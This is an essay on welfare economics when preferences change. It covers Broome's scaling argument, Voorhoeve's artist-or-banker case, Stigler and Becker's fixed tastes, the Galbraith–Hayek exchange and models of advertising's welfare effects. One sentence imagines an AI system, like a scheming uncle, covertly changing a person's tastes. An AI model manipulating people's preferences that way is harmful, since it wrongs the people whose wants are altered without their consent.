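# Can a change in what people want be an improvement? Endogenous preferences, welfare economics and preference manipulation

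## Wants as the measure of welfare, and what happens when they change

Welfare economics is the study of whether one state of affairs is better for people than another, such as whether a tax, a new road or a different way of organising work leaves them better or worse off. Economists usually judge this by people's preferences, meaning how they rank the options, or simply what they want. This is easiest when preferences stay the same, but they often change, because schools, jobs, advertisements and past habits all shape what people go on to want. When the thing being judged is itself one of these influences, economists speak of endogenous preferences. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) asked how anyone could evaluate an economic system "with a measuring rod that itself changes with the system".

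### From rankings to welfare

Suppose Ann would most like to spend a free week in the mountains, then at the sea, then at home. An economist can represent this ranking with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, called utilities. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would do equally well, because these utilities are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. They don't measure how much Ann prefers the mountains, and they can't be compared with her neighbour's utilities.

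Using preferences to measure welfare requires an assumption, the preference-satisfaction view, which holds that a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, gives the strict version, on which one alternative is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Economists often add that choices reveal preferences, so what Ann buys shows what she prefers and therefore what is good for her. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, suspects that ease of measurement may be the only attraction of combining these views. Choices can also reflect false beliefs or duty. In an example Fanciullo takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Jill would prefer wine at dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. And someone who takes on a harm in place of a friend gets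 what she prefers but may well be worse off.

One way to repair this measure is to count only the preferences a person would have if she knew the facts and reasoned well. That helps with false beliefs but does little about changing tastes, since two well-informed people can rank the same lives differently, and so can one person at different times.

The Pareto principle lets economists judge a change that affects many people without weighing Ann's welfare against her neighbour's. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if at least one person prefers the result and nobody prefers things as they were. Most policies have losers, though, so in practice economists often turn to willingness to pay and look for the sum of money that each person would regard as equal to her gain or loss. One version, the equivalent variation, is the change in Ann's budget that would make her as well off without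 the reform as she would be with it. She might value a new rail line as much as an extra 400 euros a year. Economists can then add up these sums to see whether the winners could compensate the losers.

The 400 euros still depends on Ann's ranking, because it is the amount at which she is indifferent given her current tastes. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel quote an earlier paper by von Weizsäcker, from 1971, in which he says that the theorems showing that competitive markets produce Pareto-efficient results assume fixed tastes. He thought those theorems would remain more or less intact if tastes changed because of something outside the economy, but that economists had not studied in enough depth the case where the economy itself changes tastes.

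### What is and isn't a change of tastes

People often change their behaviour without changing their tastes, meaning the part of their preferences that does not depend on beliefs, prices or income. A man who stops ordering oysters because he has read that the bay is polluted has new information, but he always ranked clean food above tainted food. A smoker who cuts down when the tax goes up faces a new price. A family that starts eating out after a pay rise can now afford something it already ranked highly. A woman who learns Italian and then buys Italian novels has acquired a skill. Tastes have changed only if a person's ranking still flips when facts, prices, income and abilities are held fixed.

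Higher cigarette prices and a declining taste for smoking both reduce tobacco sales, and in real data the two effects are mixed together. *Prices versus preferences*, a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, separates them by calculating the smallest change in tastes that would explain what people bought.

The line between skill and taste is harder to draw, and people disagree about where it is. Albert and Hahnel treat childhood piano lessons as shaping a later preference for classical concerts over rock. Under the approach Stigler and Becker take in *De Gustibus*, the same lessons build up "consumption capital", which changes how the listener satisfies tastes that stay the same. A commentary in Mises Daily objects that this defines "changes in taste out of existence".

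Sorting the cases matters because only a change of tastes alters the standard by which welfare is measured. In the other cases, a single ranking covers the situations before and after the change. Some apparent changes of taste are harmless for the same reason. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes a woman who, where her own interest is concerned, cares only about pleasure. She plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by the day itself she has come to prefer steak. The better dinner for her is whichever she will enjoy more, since pleasure has been her standard throughout. It becomes hard to say which option is better for someone when their standard changes too.

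### Two lives, two sets of tastes

Voorhoeve's main case is of that harder kind. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school instead. If he goes, he will become a successful banker and his tastes will change, so that he will want to compete and win in finance and will see no value in art. That life would be worse than his current one by his present tastes, even counting the money, but the best open to him by the tastes he would have as a banker. Nobody tricks or forces him, and he is well informed and thinking clearly both before and after the change.

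A person living life A compares it with another life, B, and his tastes depend on which life he lives. The tastes he has in A may favor either life, and so may the tastes he would have in B.

| Pattern | By tastes formed in A | By tastes formed in B | Is the move from A to B an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each favours its own life | A is better | B is better | No by the old tastes, yes by the new |
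| Each favours the other life | B is better | A is better | Yes by the old tastes, no by the new |
| Both favour B | B is better | B is better | Yes |

(If both favour A, the move is a loss, and that is equally clear.)

Paul is in the top row. Von Weizsäcker calls tastes like his "adaptive", meaning that people come to value what they have more highly than they would if they had something else. He thinks this is realistic and a product of human evolution. The middle row shows what he calls the anti-adaptive pattern. A city dweller longs for the country, moves there, and then longs for the city. Each move looks like a gain beforehand and a mistake afterwards, and such a person could go back and forth for ever.

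The bottom row is the only one where the preference-satisfaction view gives a verdict that none of its adherents could dispute. In the top row, they have to choose between the tastes Paul starts with and the tastes he ends up with, and Voorhoeve argues that both choices are bad. If they use his final tastes, whatever helps him remain the artist he wants to be counts for less than whatever would turn him into someone easier to satisfy. If they use his initial tastes, they judge a contented banker to be badly off by values he no longer holds.

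### Why the utility numbers cannot be subtracted

Broome uses a simple example to show why comparing Paul's utility before and after the change does not solve this problem.

A person's life contains some amount of comfort, *c*, and some amount of excitement, *e*. Comfort is addictive: the more of it she is having, the more weight she gives it. Write *k* for the comfort she is actually having. Her preferences are then

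U = (*k*/100) log *c* + (1 − *k*/100) log *e*.

One life has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and another has 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. The formula ranks the comfortable life higher while she has 60 units of comfort and the exciting life higher while she has 40, as in the top row of the table.

Now, utility is ordinal, so anyone may rescale it as long as the order of the options stays the same. Nothing requires the scale to be the same for every value of *k*. Broome divides the whole expression by *k*/100. For any given *k* this leaves every ranking and every choice untouched, and multiplying by *k*/100 would be just as legitimate. Here is what happens (with natural logarithms) to a person who moves from the comfortable life to the exciting one and whose tastes follow:

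| Scale | Comfortable life, by comfort tastes | Exciting life, by excitement tastes |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| U divided by *k*/100 | 6.55 | 9.83 |
| U multiplied by *k*/100 | 2.36 | 1.57 |

Her utility stayed level, rose by half, or fell by a third, depending only on the choice of scale. All three rows describe the same person with the same preferences, formed in the same way, and no choice she could make would distinguish between them. In Broome's terms, *k* is a cause of her preferences, and she has not been ranking values of *k*.

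The slip looks too obvious for a professional to make, but Broome finds it in a 1978 paper on addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. Yaari assumed that one stream of consumption is better for a person than another if it raises her utility at some date and lowers it at none. Take a drinker whose utility tomorrow is (today's whisky × tomorrow's whisky) + tomorrow's bread. More whisky today pushes the number up. Divide through by today's whisky, which changes nothing about what she will prefer tomorrow, and more whisky today pushes the number down. (Broome notes that Yaari evidently saw the mistake and avoided it in later work.)

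Using a measure of utility that also records how strongly a person prefers things doesn't help much. Voorhoeve measures strength with lotteries. He gives the best prospect by Paul's tastes the value 1 and the worst the value 0, and values everything else by the gamble between those two that Paul would accept in exchange for it. On Paul's scale as an artist, his present life is 0.8 and the banker's life is 0.3. On his scale as a banker, the banker's life is 1. One could say that Paul has gone from 0.8 to 1. But the two scales share endpoints only because someone decided that every set of tastes should run from 0 to 1, and Paul the artist, who puts the new life at 0.3, has no reason to accept that decision.

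Applied economists face the same problem. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, say that comparing utility numbers across different tastes "is not meaningful". They instead use today's tastes throughout, and ask how much people's resources would have to change for them to be indifferent, by those tastes, between what was available then and what is available now. Measured American productivity grew by 60 percent between 1947 and 2014, while spending moved towards industries in which productivity grows slowly. If rising incomes and changing tastes were the whole cause of that shift, the growth that matters for welfare, judged by today's tastes, was only 47 percent. Baqaee and Burstein contrast their method with that of Redding and Weinstein, who use the size of utility numbers. That is possible, but it requires an extra assumption about the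 scale, and the results then depend on that assumption. Using today's tastes throughout also does not show whether it was good for people to acquire them, because the method values only the change in what people can have.

### The both-tastes test

One modest rule, which we can call the both-tastes test, survives all this. A change counts as an improvement if the old tastes and the new tastes both rank the result higher. This applies the Pareto principle within a single person, treating the earlier and later selves as two people. The test compares the two lives by the old tastes and then by the new ones, but never compares a number on one scale with a number on the other, so it avoids Yaari's mistake. It also doesn't require anyone to say which tastes are better.

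The drawback is that the test gives no answer in the top two rows of the table, and Broome's example gives some idea of how large that gap is. By comfort tastes, moving to the exciting life is about as bad as losing 8 percent of everything. By excitement tastes, the same move is a gain of about 8 percent. If the tastes stay the same but the exciting life becomes more than about 8 percent richer in both goods, both sets of tastes favour it and the test gives an answer. That gap isn't wide, but these tastes are not very different. Suppose instead that a person adapts to 90 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and the alternative is 10 of comfort and 90 of excitement. By the same formula, the exciting life would have to be nearly six times richer before both sets of tastes favoured it. The more a way of life shapes people's tastes to suit it, the less often the test can judge a move away from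 it, and those are mostly the cases for which people wanted a test.

Agreement between the two sets of tastes is also weaker evidence than it looks if the same deprivation shaped both. But this is an objection to the preference-satisfaction view, and it applies to the test only because the test relies on that view.

John Harsanyi, later a Nobel laureate for his work in game theory, took up the problem of judging welfare when tastes change in *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). Albert and Hahnel name him among the few who brought the subject into economics journals in that decade. *The Homeless Observer* (2010), a history of his early work, describes him as preoccupied with how an observer can learn about other people, at first through empathetic understanding. His utilitarianism also gave him a strong reason to want comparisons across tastes, because it defines social utility "in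 terms of people's personal preferences" (quoted in *Individual preferences and social justice*), and these differ from person to person.

The argument most closely associated with Harsanyi is meant to produce a ranking that everyone shares. Broome traces its outline to a 1955 paper and its full version to a 1977 book. The argument runs roughly as follows. A person's preferences have causes, such as upbringing, education and biology. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have exactly the same preferences, so a single formula, with all the causes as inputs, covers everybody. The formula can be extended to preferences over packages that combine living conditions with the character of the person who lives in them. If the formula is the same for all, everyone should rank these packages alike, and the shared ranking can settle whether the artist or the banker is better off. Harsanyi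 had different people in mind, but the argument would work equally well for one person before and after a change.

Broome replies that the single formula contains many rankings rather than one. It has a ranking for each setting of the causes, just as the comfort formula has one for each value of *k*. He offers himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values and pay. He expects the financial adviser to prefer the opposite, and knowing exactly why they differ does not make them agree. This seems right, and it undermines the hope of getting past the both-tastes test using preferences alone. Broome accepts that we can compare how well off different people are, but he concludes that the basis for doing so must be something other than preferences.

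### Three questions that run together

Cases like Paul's are confusing partly because people ask several questions about them at once: whether he is better off, whether his new wants are better than his old ones, and, if someone changed them, whether they were entitled to.

Whether a person's wants have improved and whether she is better off can have different answers. A girl whose teacher gives her a love of opera, in a town with no opera house, may end up with better taste and a more frustrating life. Bertrand Russell, in a remark that Albert and Hahnel quote, observed that a person may prefer bridge to poetry and still think it better to prefer poetry. That judgement, like Frank Knight's view that people want better wants, is about the wants themselves and leaves open which preference brings more enjoyment. On Albert and Hahnel's reading, John Stuart Mill treated the two questions as one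 by holding that cultivated preferences are superior because satisfying them yields more pleasure, but this is a substantive claim about pleasure that could turn out false.

Whether anyone is entitled to change a person's wants is a further question, separate from whether the change makes that person better off. Suppose Paul's uncle, tired of lending him money, slips him a drug that gives him a banker's tastes, and Paul goes on to a career he regards as the best life possible. Someone could grant that Paul is better off and still think that the uncle wronged him. The same is true if an advertiser, a government or an AI system takes the uncle's place. Voorhoeve allows that coercion, or interference with a person's ability to think, might discredit the person's later opinion of his own life, so how the change came about can matter to welfare too. He then sets such cases aside and supposes that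 Paul's tastes changed gradually through time and the company of friends. The artist and the banker still disagree as much as before, which is good evidence that their disagreement doesn't depend on the uncle's interference.

The both-tastes test concerns only whether Paul is better off. If he had always envied bankers and the drug had only made him keener, the move would pass the test despite the drug.

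## The view that tastes should be treated as fixed, and the case of advertising

Many economists avoid judging changes of taste by assuming that tastes don't change. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall knew that people who hear good music often come to want more of it. He set such cases aside by assuming that too little time passes for anyone's character or tastes to change. In 1932 Lionel Robbins popularised a definition of economics as the study of how people use means to reach given ends, which left the ends outside the subject.

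### Why economists leave taste change out

One reason economists treat tastes as fixed is a division of labour, in which they study prices, incomes and markets and leave the origin of wants to psychologists and anthropologists. To forecast the effect of a fuel tax, an economist needs to know how much less people will drive when petrol costs more, but not why they like driving. Friedman (1953) defended this approach on methodological grounds. He argued that economists should test a theory against how people behave in markets, and he compared asking businessmen about their motives to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. By that standard, economists can assume fixed tastes even though real tastes change, as long as their forecasts are accurate.

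Economists also worry that "tastes changed" can explain anything. Suppose the price of coffee falls and people buy less of it. This is evidence against the theory that lower prices raise sales, but an economist who may appeal to tastes can say that people now like coffee less. If people had bought more, the economist could have counted that as support for the theory. Stigler and Becker call changes in taste "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has bogged down. Forecasting is also harder if tastes can change, since past responses to prices are a guide to future ones only if tastes stay roughly the same.

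The last reason for treating tastes as fixed is respect for people's own judgement. An economist who judges a woman's new wants to be worse than her old ones seems to replace her tastes with his own, and a government that acts on his opinion spends her money on what he approves of. If economists take everyone's wants as given, nobody has to judge which wants are better.

The first two reasons are good reasons to treat tastes as fixed when forecasting behaviour, but not when judging welfare. Two theories can fit everything people buy and still imply different conclusions about whether those people are better off, in which case Friedman's test can't be used to choose between them. Respect does bear on welfare, but deferring to a person's judgement only works if the person has a single judgement, and Paul, the artist who could become a banker, has two.

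### Music as something people learn to produce

Stigler and Becker's 1977 paper makes the bolder proposal that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are stable over time and much the same for everyone. They propose that a patient economist will find a difference in prices or incomes behind any difference in behaviour. On the older view, an economist who reaches a difference in tastes must leave the problem to someone else. Stigler and Becker argue that he never needs to reach that point.

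Their method is to separate what people buy from what they want. People buy concert tickets, heroin and jewellery, but what they want is music appreciation, euphoria and prestige, and they produce these "commodities" for themselves, using purchases, time and skill. For music, the model has three parts:

- Utility depends on music appreciation, *M*, and on everything else, *Z*. The formula U(*M*, *Z*) never changes.
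- Appreciation depends on the hours spent listening, *t*, and on accumulated skill, *S*, which Stigler and Becker call music capital. More skill makes each hour more productive.
- Skill depends on education and on how much music the person has appreciated in the past.

Suppose Ann could earn 20 euros an hour, so that an hour of listening costs her 20 euros in lost pay. When she is new to classical music, an hour yields one unit of appreciation, which therefore costs 20 euros. Ten years later her skill has quadrupled, an hour yields four units, and a unit costs 5 euros. She now consumes more music appreciation for the same reason that she would eat more strawberries if they became cheaper. (The real cost to the beginner is somewhat below 20 euros, because each early hour also builds skill that saves time later. This discount shrinks with age, as fewer years remain in which to use the skill.)

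Whether Ann also spends more hours on music depends on how much more appreciation she wants when each unit takes less time. Suppose each unit comes to take a quarter of the time it used to. If a 1 percent fall in that time always raises the appreciation she wants by about 2 percent, she wants sixteen times as much and spends four times as many hours on music. If it raises the amount she wants by only half a percent, she wants twice as much and spends half as many hours.

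Stigler and Becker treat heroin as a case where exposure has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from later doses, so euphoria becomes more expensive the more he has had. If a dose comes to yield a quarter as much euphoria, and his demand for euphoria responds as weakly as in the second version of Ann's case, he ends up with half the euphoria and uses twice the heroin. On this account his use grows because he is insensitive to cost, whereas most people would say that he is insensitive to cost because he is addicted. Stigler and Becker also suggest a test for habits in which use grows with exposure. Such a habit is probably "beneficial" if demand is sensitive to price and probably "harmful" if it is not.

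"Harmful" here means only that past use lowers the capacity for later enjoyment, and Stigler and Becker say explicitly that it doesn't mean the user is unwise. A user who accurately foresaw the consequences and took heroin anyway is better off than if someone had stopped him. Taxes on cigarettes, or prison for heroin dealers, would mostly take resources away from addicts without reducing their use by much. A technology that reduced the loss of capacity would help them, and Stigler and Becker tentatively suggest methadone.

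On this view, music lessons let Ann have more of something she always wanted. They benefit her in the same way as a cheaper piano would, and they are worth providing if the benefit exceeds the cost. Nobody has to compare her tastes before and after the lessons, because they stay the same.

On this view, Paul's case should be just as easy, because business school would change his skills but not his ranking of things like excitement, prestige and comfort. But this has the same problem as Harsanyi's shared ranking, because the artist and the banker still disagree. A defender of fixed tastes can say that one of them is mistaken about how much he would enjoy the other's life, and sometimes this will be true. If neither is mistaken, the defender has to give up the single ranking.

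### The same choices under two descriptions

Suppose we have a complete record of the hours Ann spends on music, at every price and income, for ten years. One economist says her taste for music has grown. Another says her taste is the same and her skill has grown. The first writes her utility as V(*t*, *Z*; *S*), a ranking of hours and other goods that shifts as *S* rises. The second writes it as U(*M*(*t*, *S*), *Z*). These are the same function, so they lead to the same choices, and we could not use any record of how she spends her time to decide between them. Stigler and Becker come close to saying this when they remark that one could equally describe exposure as raising the marginal utility of time spent on music.

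Ann's decision to pay for lessons does not settle the matter. She might be investing in a skill, but she would also pay for them if she expected her taste for music to grow and cared about satisfying the taste she will have.

The two descriptions fit her behaviour equally well, but only one implies that she has gained. Her trained ear might also make her wince at playing she used to enjoy, and she might suffer from this to the same degree however she spends her week. Because this loss would depend on *S* alone, it would not affect how she divides her time between music and other things, but it could be large enough to leave her worse off than when she started. An economist who models her training as a growing stock of capital, with no such loss, is assuming that she has gained.

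Words like "capital" and "skill" can obscure what kind of change a person has undergone. Three different changes could explain why a man who has spent ten years in a monotonous job no longer minds it and stays. He may have acquired the skill of getting contentment out of dull work, which would be a gain. He may have lost the ability to enjoy anything more demanding, which would be a loss. Or his tastes may have changed, so that he now wants something different from what he wanted at twenty.

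Stigler and Becker would answer that their assumption is justified by its predictions. They predict that older people will adapt less than young people to a lasting change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years to benefit from the effort of learning new ways. They also expect fashion to affect things that other people can see and that wear out soon, such as clothes, but not car pistons. These predictions are sensible, but someone who thinks that tastes settle with age would also make the first one. The test for harmful habits is more distinctive, though it depends on the assumption it is supposed to support. If tastes can change, people may use more of something while their demand stays insensitive to price, because they have come to like it more.

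They say that the thesis that tastes are fixed "does not permit of direct proof" and ask economists to adopt it if it yields more useful results than the alternative. That is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it does not show that a person whose behaviour has changed is better off, or that she has merely become better at getting what she already wanted.

### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

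Advertising is the obvious test for all this, because its purpose is to get people to buy things they would not otherwise have bought. John Kenneth Galbraith made it central to *The Affluent Society* (1958), where he argued that rich countries devote too much effort to private goods and too little to public services. His argument rests on what he called the dependence effect, and it goes roughly like this:

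1. Many of the wants that remain unsatisfied in a rich society are not wants that people would have if left to themselves.
2. The process of production creates these wants, partly because people see what others have and partly because firms advertise.
3. A want that exists only because someone contrived it is not urgent, and satisfying it has little or no value.
4. So a rich society gains little from producing more private goods, and should expand its public services.

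Ackerman (2022) observes that people who study marketing often share Galbraith's belief in the second premise, that advertising can shape preferences.

Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He accepts the first premise and extends it to nearly everything. Our innate wants, he says, are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and we learn to want the rest because we live among people who have it. He objects to the third premise. Nobody wanted to read Jane Austen before there were novels. If a want is worthless because the product came first, then literature, music and painting are worthless too. Schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry, sometimes by employing poets, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the poetry less valuable.

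Hayek also thinks Galbraith's wording blurs the difference between saying that people's wants *depend on* what firms produce and saying that a firm *determines* them. Production is certainly one of many influences on what people want, but it doesn't follow that any firm determines it. Each firm competes with others pushing in different directions, customers also copy one another, and every customer still chooses between the offers. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he says producers can't do this.

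Hayek argues that even spending purely to keep up with the neighbours is not enough to support Galbraith's argument. He recalls Europeans who went short of food so that they could dress respectably. They may have been foolish, but their behaviour hardly shows that they had more income than they could use well.

Hayek is right about the third premise. A want can have an outside cause and still be worth satisfying, and if an outside cause were enough to condemn advertised goods, it would condemn most of civilisation too. But he has shown only that an outside cause does not by itself discredit a want, and some kinds of outside cause may. A teacher who gets a pupil to love poetry and a firm that gets the same pupil to fear that she smells have both created a want, and Hayek gives no reason to think the two wants are equally worth satisfying. Telling them apart requires a test of how a want arose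 or a view about which wants are worth having. Hayek uses such a view himself when he relies on his readers to agree that a taste for literature is good.

His point about competition is also weaker than it looks. Rival advertisers may cancel one another out when each promotes its own brand of soap, but nearly all of them urge people to buy something, and that shared influence doesn't cancel out. Galbraith's complaint was about the balance between private purchases and public services, so it could be correct even if no firm has much power over anyone's choice of soap. Neither man's argument can settle how much power advertisers have, together or separately, because that is a question of fact.

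### Judging advertising by the tastes before and after it

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, asked a more tractable question. They supposed that advertising changes tastes and asked whether firms advertise too much, judged first by the tastes people had before the advertising and then by the tastes they have afterwards. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sets out their argument for a monopoly. The argument assumes that each extra unit of output costs the same to produce and that advertising raises both sales and the price. Its only rule about welfare is that the outcomes being compared must be judged by the same tastes.

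An invented market shows how this works. A firm can produce its good at no cost. If it sells *Q* units and buys *A* units of advertising, it can charge 12 + *A* − *Q* euros per unit, so each unit of advertising adds a euro to what people will pay. The advertising costs *A*² euros, and the firm's profit is highest when *A* = 4. Total welfare is the value of the good to buyers minus the cost of the advertising, so it includes the firm's profit.

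| Campaign | Price | Units sold | Profit | Total welfare by the tastes before any advertising | Total welfare by the tastes after the full campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*A* = 0) | 6 | 6 | 36 | 54 | 78 |
| Half (*A* = 2) | 7 | 7 | 45 | 55.5 | 83.5 |
| Full (*A* = 4) | 8 | 8 | 48 | 48 | 80 |

Welfare figures can be compared only within a column, because the two columns rest on different tastes. The full campaign is worse than no campaign by the old tastes and better by the new ones, so whether the firm should have advertised at all depends on which tastes count. But the half campaign is better than the full one by both sets of tastes. Dixit and Norman can therefore conclude that the firm advertises too much without choosing between the old and new tastes. The both-tastes test works in a similar way for a single person.

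The explanation lies in the price. When advertising pushes it up, people pay more for units that they would have bought anyway. The firm counts this as a gain, but its gain is the buyers' loss and adds nothing to the total. For a small increase in advertising, Bagwell gives the result as

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price),

and it holds by either set of tastes. At the most profitable level of advertising, a little more leaves profit unchanged, so only the negative part remains. Buyers do worse than the totals suggest. Even by the tastes that the full campaign gives them, the surplus of what they get over what they pay is 42 euros at the old price and quantity and only 32 at the new ones.

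The argument holds only if advertising raises the price. In the textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare*, Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) show that when advertising only changes tastes, a monopoly advertises too much if advertising raises the price, too little if it lowers the price, and the right amount if the price stays the same. Bagwell finds mixed evidence on whether advertising raises prices.

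In *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the original paper, Shapiro (1980) identified a further problem that arises when there is more than one buyer. Suppose a shop has one raincoat, and before the campaign Ben buys it. By the tastes people have after the campaign, Ann would get much more out of it than Ben. If advertising leads her to buy it instead, there is a gain even though sales are unchanged. Dixit and Norman miss such gains because they assume that before the campaign the goods were already going to the people who would value them most after it. This is a serious objection to their claim about the later tastes, particularly when an advertisement tells people about a product they had never heard of.

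Even if both objections fail, their result is about the amount of advertising, and answering the yes-or-no question still requires choosing between the earlier and later tastes. Tremblay and Tremblay suggest using the earlier tastes when an advertisement persuades and the later ones when it informs. Someone who learns from an advertisement that broccoli is healthy was getting the health benefit before she knew about it, so her informed valuation is the better guide. But many advertisements do both. Stigler and Becker point out that a plain offer to sell a real dollar bill for ten cents is highly persuasive, while a silly claim that Napoleon would have beaten Wellington with the firm's machine gun still informs the reader that machine guns were not available in 1814.

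### Advertisements as goods

Economists who treat tastes as fixed describe the same advertising campaigns in two ways. In Stigler and Becker's version, an advertisement gives people knowledge, "real or fancied", about how much of some commodity a product will yield. If a woman comes to believe that a jar of face cream is twice as effective as she had thought, the price of good skin, as she sees it, has halved, and she buys more cream although her tastes haven't changed. Her purchases are the same whether or not the claim is true, but if it is false her welfare is much lower, because she is paying for results she doesn't get.

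Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat advertisements as one of the things people have fixed preferences about. Utility is U(*A*, *X*, *Y*), where *A* is advertising, *X* is the advertised good and *Y* is everything else, and more *A* makes each unit of *X* more desirable. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares advertising and the advertised good to films and popcorn. Going to the cinema makes people want popcorn, but nobody says that the film has changed their tastes. Likewise, a fashionable brand may offer more prestige when everyone has seen it advertised.

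This changes the conclusion about the invented market. If the extra euros people will pay after the campaign reflect a real benefit that the advertising provides, such as prestige, then there is a single ranking throughout, and we can compare 54 euros of welfare without advertising with 80 after the full campaign. Expanding the campaign from *A* = 4 to *A* = 6 would raise welfare to 85.5 euros, but the firm would earn less, so it stops at 4. By this measure, the firm advertises too little. Bagwell explains that this can happen because the firm cannot charge each buyer for the full added benefit. Becker and Murphy show that a monopoly always advertises too little if its advertisements are a good and don't raise the price. If the price does rise, the two effects work in opposite directions, and either may be larger.

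So with the same prices, sales and costs, firms may be advertising far too much or not enough, depending on whether the campaign changed people's tastes or gave them something they already wanted. We can't tell which from sales figures. This is the same difficulty as with Ann's music, except that here a decision about whether to tax or subsidise advertising could depend on the answer.

Becker and Murphy's theory also gives grounds for criticising advertisements. It classes an advertisement as a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if they would have to be paid to see it. They think that television and radio advertisements are mostly bads, and that broadcasters provide enjoyable programmes to compensate people for sitting through them. An advertisement can make people unhappy and still raise sales, just as divorce or unemployment often leads people to drink more. According to Chicago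 Booth's account of the theory, such advertisements work by producing anxiety and envy, or guilt towards parents and children. An economist who treats tastes as fixed can therefore condemn the firm that taught the pupil to fear that she smells, because she would have paid not to see its advertisement.

This improves on looking only at sales, because it also counts people's attitudes to the advertisement itself as evidence. But their willingness to watch is good evidence only if they can refuse. Bagwell notes that someone who dislikes an advertisement on a passing bus cannot avoid it and receives no programme in return, so firms may produce too much of this kind of advertising, as they do with pollution.

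People can also change their minds about an advertisement after seeing it. A man who would have paid to avoid a campaign for luxury watches might later be glad that it made him care about them. Becker and Murphy could say that he had misjudged how much he would enjoy wearing a good watch. But he may have predicted his enjoyment perfectly and still hoped never to become someone who cared about such things. In that case he is in Paul's position, and we cannot determine which of his rankings to use by treating the advertisement as a good.

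## Frank Knight's view that people want better wants

Stigler and Becker treat tastes as fixed, while Dixit and Norman let advertising change them, but both pairs judge a person's welfare by how well she satisfies some given set of tastes. Frank Knight, an American economist who taught at Iowa in the 1920s and later at Chicago, thought this misdescribes what people want. His *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) had limited economics to activity aimed at satisfying wants "conceived as given and permanent entities". A year later, in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) asked whether wants really are given and permanent, and called them "the most obstinately unknown of all the unknowns" in economics.

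### The argument of 1922

The essay takes its title from the theory that economic motives determine the course of history, but Knight uses that theory mainly as a way into a more general question, which is whether ethics is a subject of its own or only a higher kind of economics. The central argument goes roughly like this:

1. A science needs data that stay put. If the thing it describes keeps changing, true statements about it soon become false.
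2. Wants change and grow by their nature, and not only because outside influences push them about.
3. People treat their own present wants as provisional. What an ordinary person chiefly wants is "more, and better wants".
4. So economists can treat wants as settled facts only roughly and for a time, and satisfying the wants people happen to have can't be the whole of what is valuable.

Other critics had already said that wants are unstable. Knight quotes the economist J. M. Clark, who remarked in 1918 that within a single business "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy". Knight's second premise goes further, because it implies that people's wants would not settle down even if the sales department closed. He compares ordinary life to a game of chess, in which a player acts as if capturing his opponent's pieces were the supreme value in life, though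 he knows that it isn't and took up the aim more or less by accident. Knight thinks most of our goals are like this. They last as long as the activity does, and reaching one is partly a way of getting to the next want.

The first premise is the weakest. The weather is always changing too, and meteorologists study it by finding rules for how it changes. A. F. McGoun criticized the essay in a 1923 article that began by drawing curves to show how wants vary. Knight answered that wants are not the kind of variable a curve can adequately represent. To support that answer, he would have to show that no rule governs how wants change, but he mostly just asserts it.

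But the part of the conclusion about value doesn't depend on this. It rests on the third premise, which is about how people see their own wants. Suppose psychologists discovered exactly how listening to music alters a person's taste. They could predict that Ann will prefer string quartets by June, but they couldn't tell from that whether her new taste would be better than her current one.

### Satisfaction and the smallest want

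Knight contrasts his view with hedonism. If the good is satisfaction, Knight says, no want is higher or lower than any other, and the best wants are the smallest and easiest to satisfy. A woman who longs to sing at La Scala should, if she can, long for boiled eggs instead. On this view, giving people new wants harms them, so a hedonist should deplore advertising, as did Thorstein Veblen, the economist who satirised the spending of the rich.

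To show that people don't live this way, Knight retells a story from Plutarch. King Pyrrhus is preparing to attack Rome, and his adviser Cineas asks what he will do after winning. Pyrrhus says he will take the rest of Italy, then Sicily, then Libya and Carthage, and after that they will relax and drink. Cineas asks what stops them from doing that now. The question pains Pyrrhus, but he doesn't change his plans. If satisfaction is what matters, Cineas is obviously right. But Knight thinks Pyrrhus is more like real people, who find boredom worse than pain or grief, and that a man with nothing to worry about soon falls in love or goes off to hunt lions.

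This is less damaging to hedonism than Knight supposed. A hedonist can measure the good by the amount of pleasure, and a good night at La Scala may bring more pleasure than any number of eggs. Having the smallest wants is best only if the good consists in having no unsatisfied wants. That view tempts people who judge a change of tastes by whether a person ends up with more of what she wants. Voorhoeve has a similar worry when he objects to turning Paul into someone easier to satisfy. Pyrrhus is also an awkward example for Knight, because he clearly wants more wants, but nothing in the story suggests that they are better.

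### Criticising wants without rules

Knight divides the study of conduct into three subjects. Economics covers how people use means to reach given ends, history covers how they came to have those ends, and what he calls the criticism of values covers whether the ends are worth having. If a man spends his savings on a racing bicycle, an economist can say whether he could have got a better one for the money, and a historian can explain why the men in his town race. Neither can tell him whether racing deserves so much of his life. Knight thinks the laws of economics are reliable only because they are abstract. The law that people prefer more wealth to less, for example, holds because "wealth" just means whatever they currently want.

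Knight kept to this division when he wrote as an economist. In a primer he first published privately in 1933, he still puts the satisfaction of wants at the end of the economic process. The economics blog Cafe Hayek reproduces the passage in *Quotation of the Day 5155* (2025).

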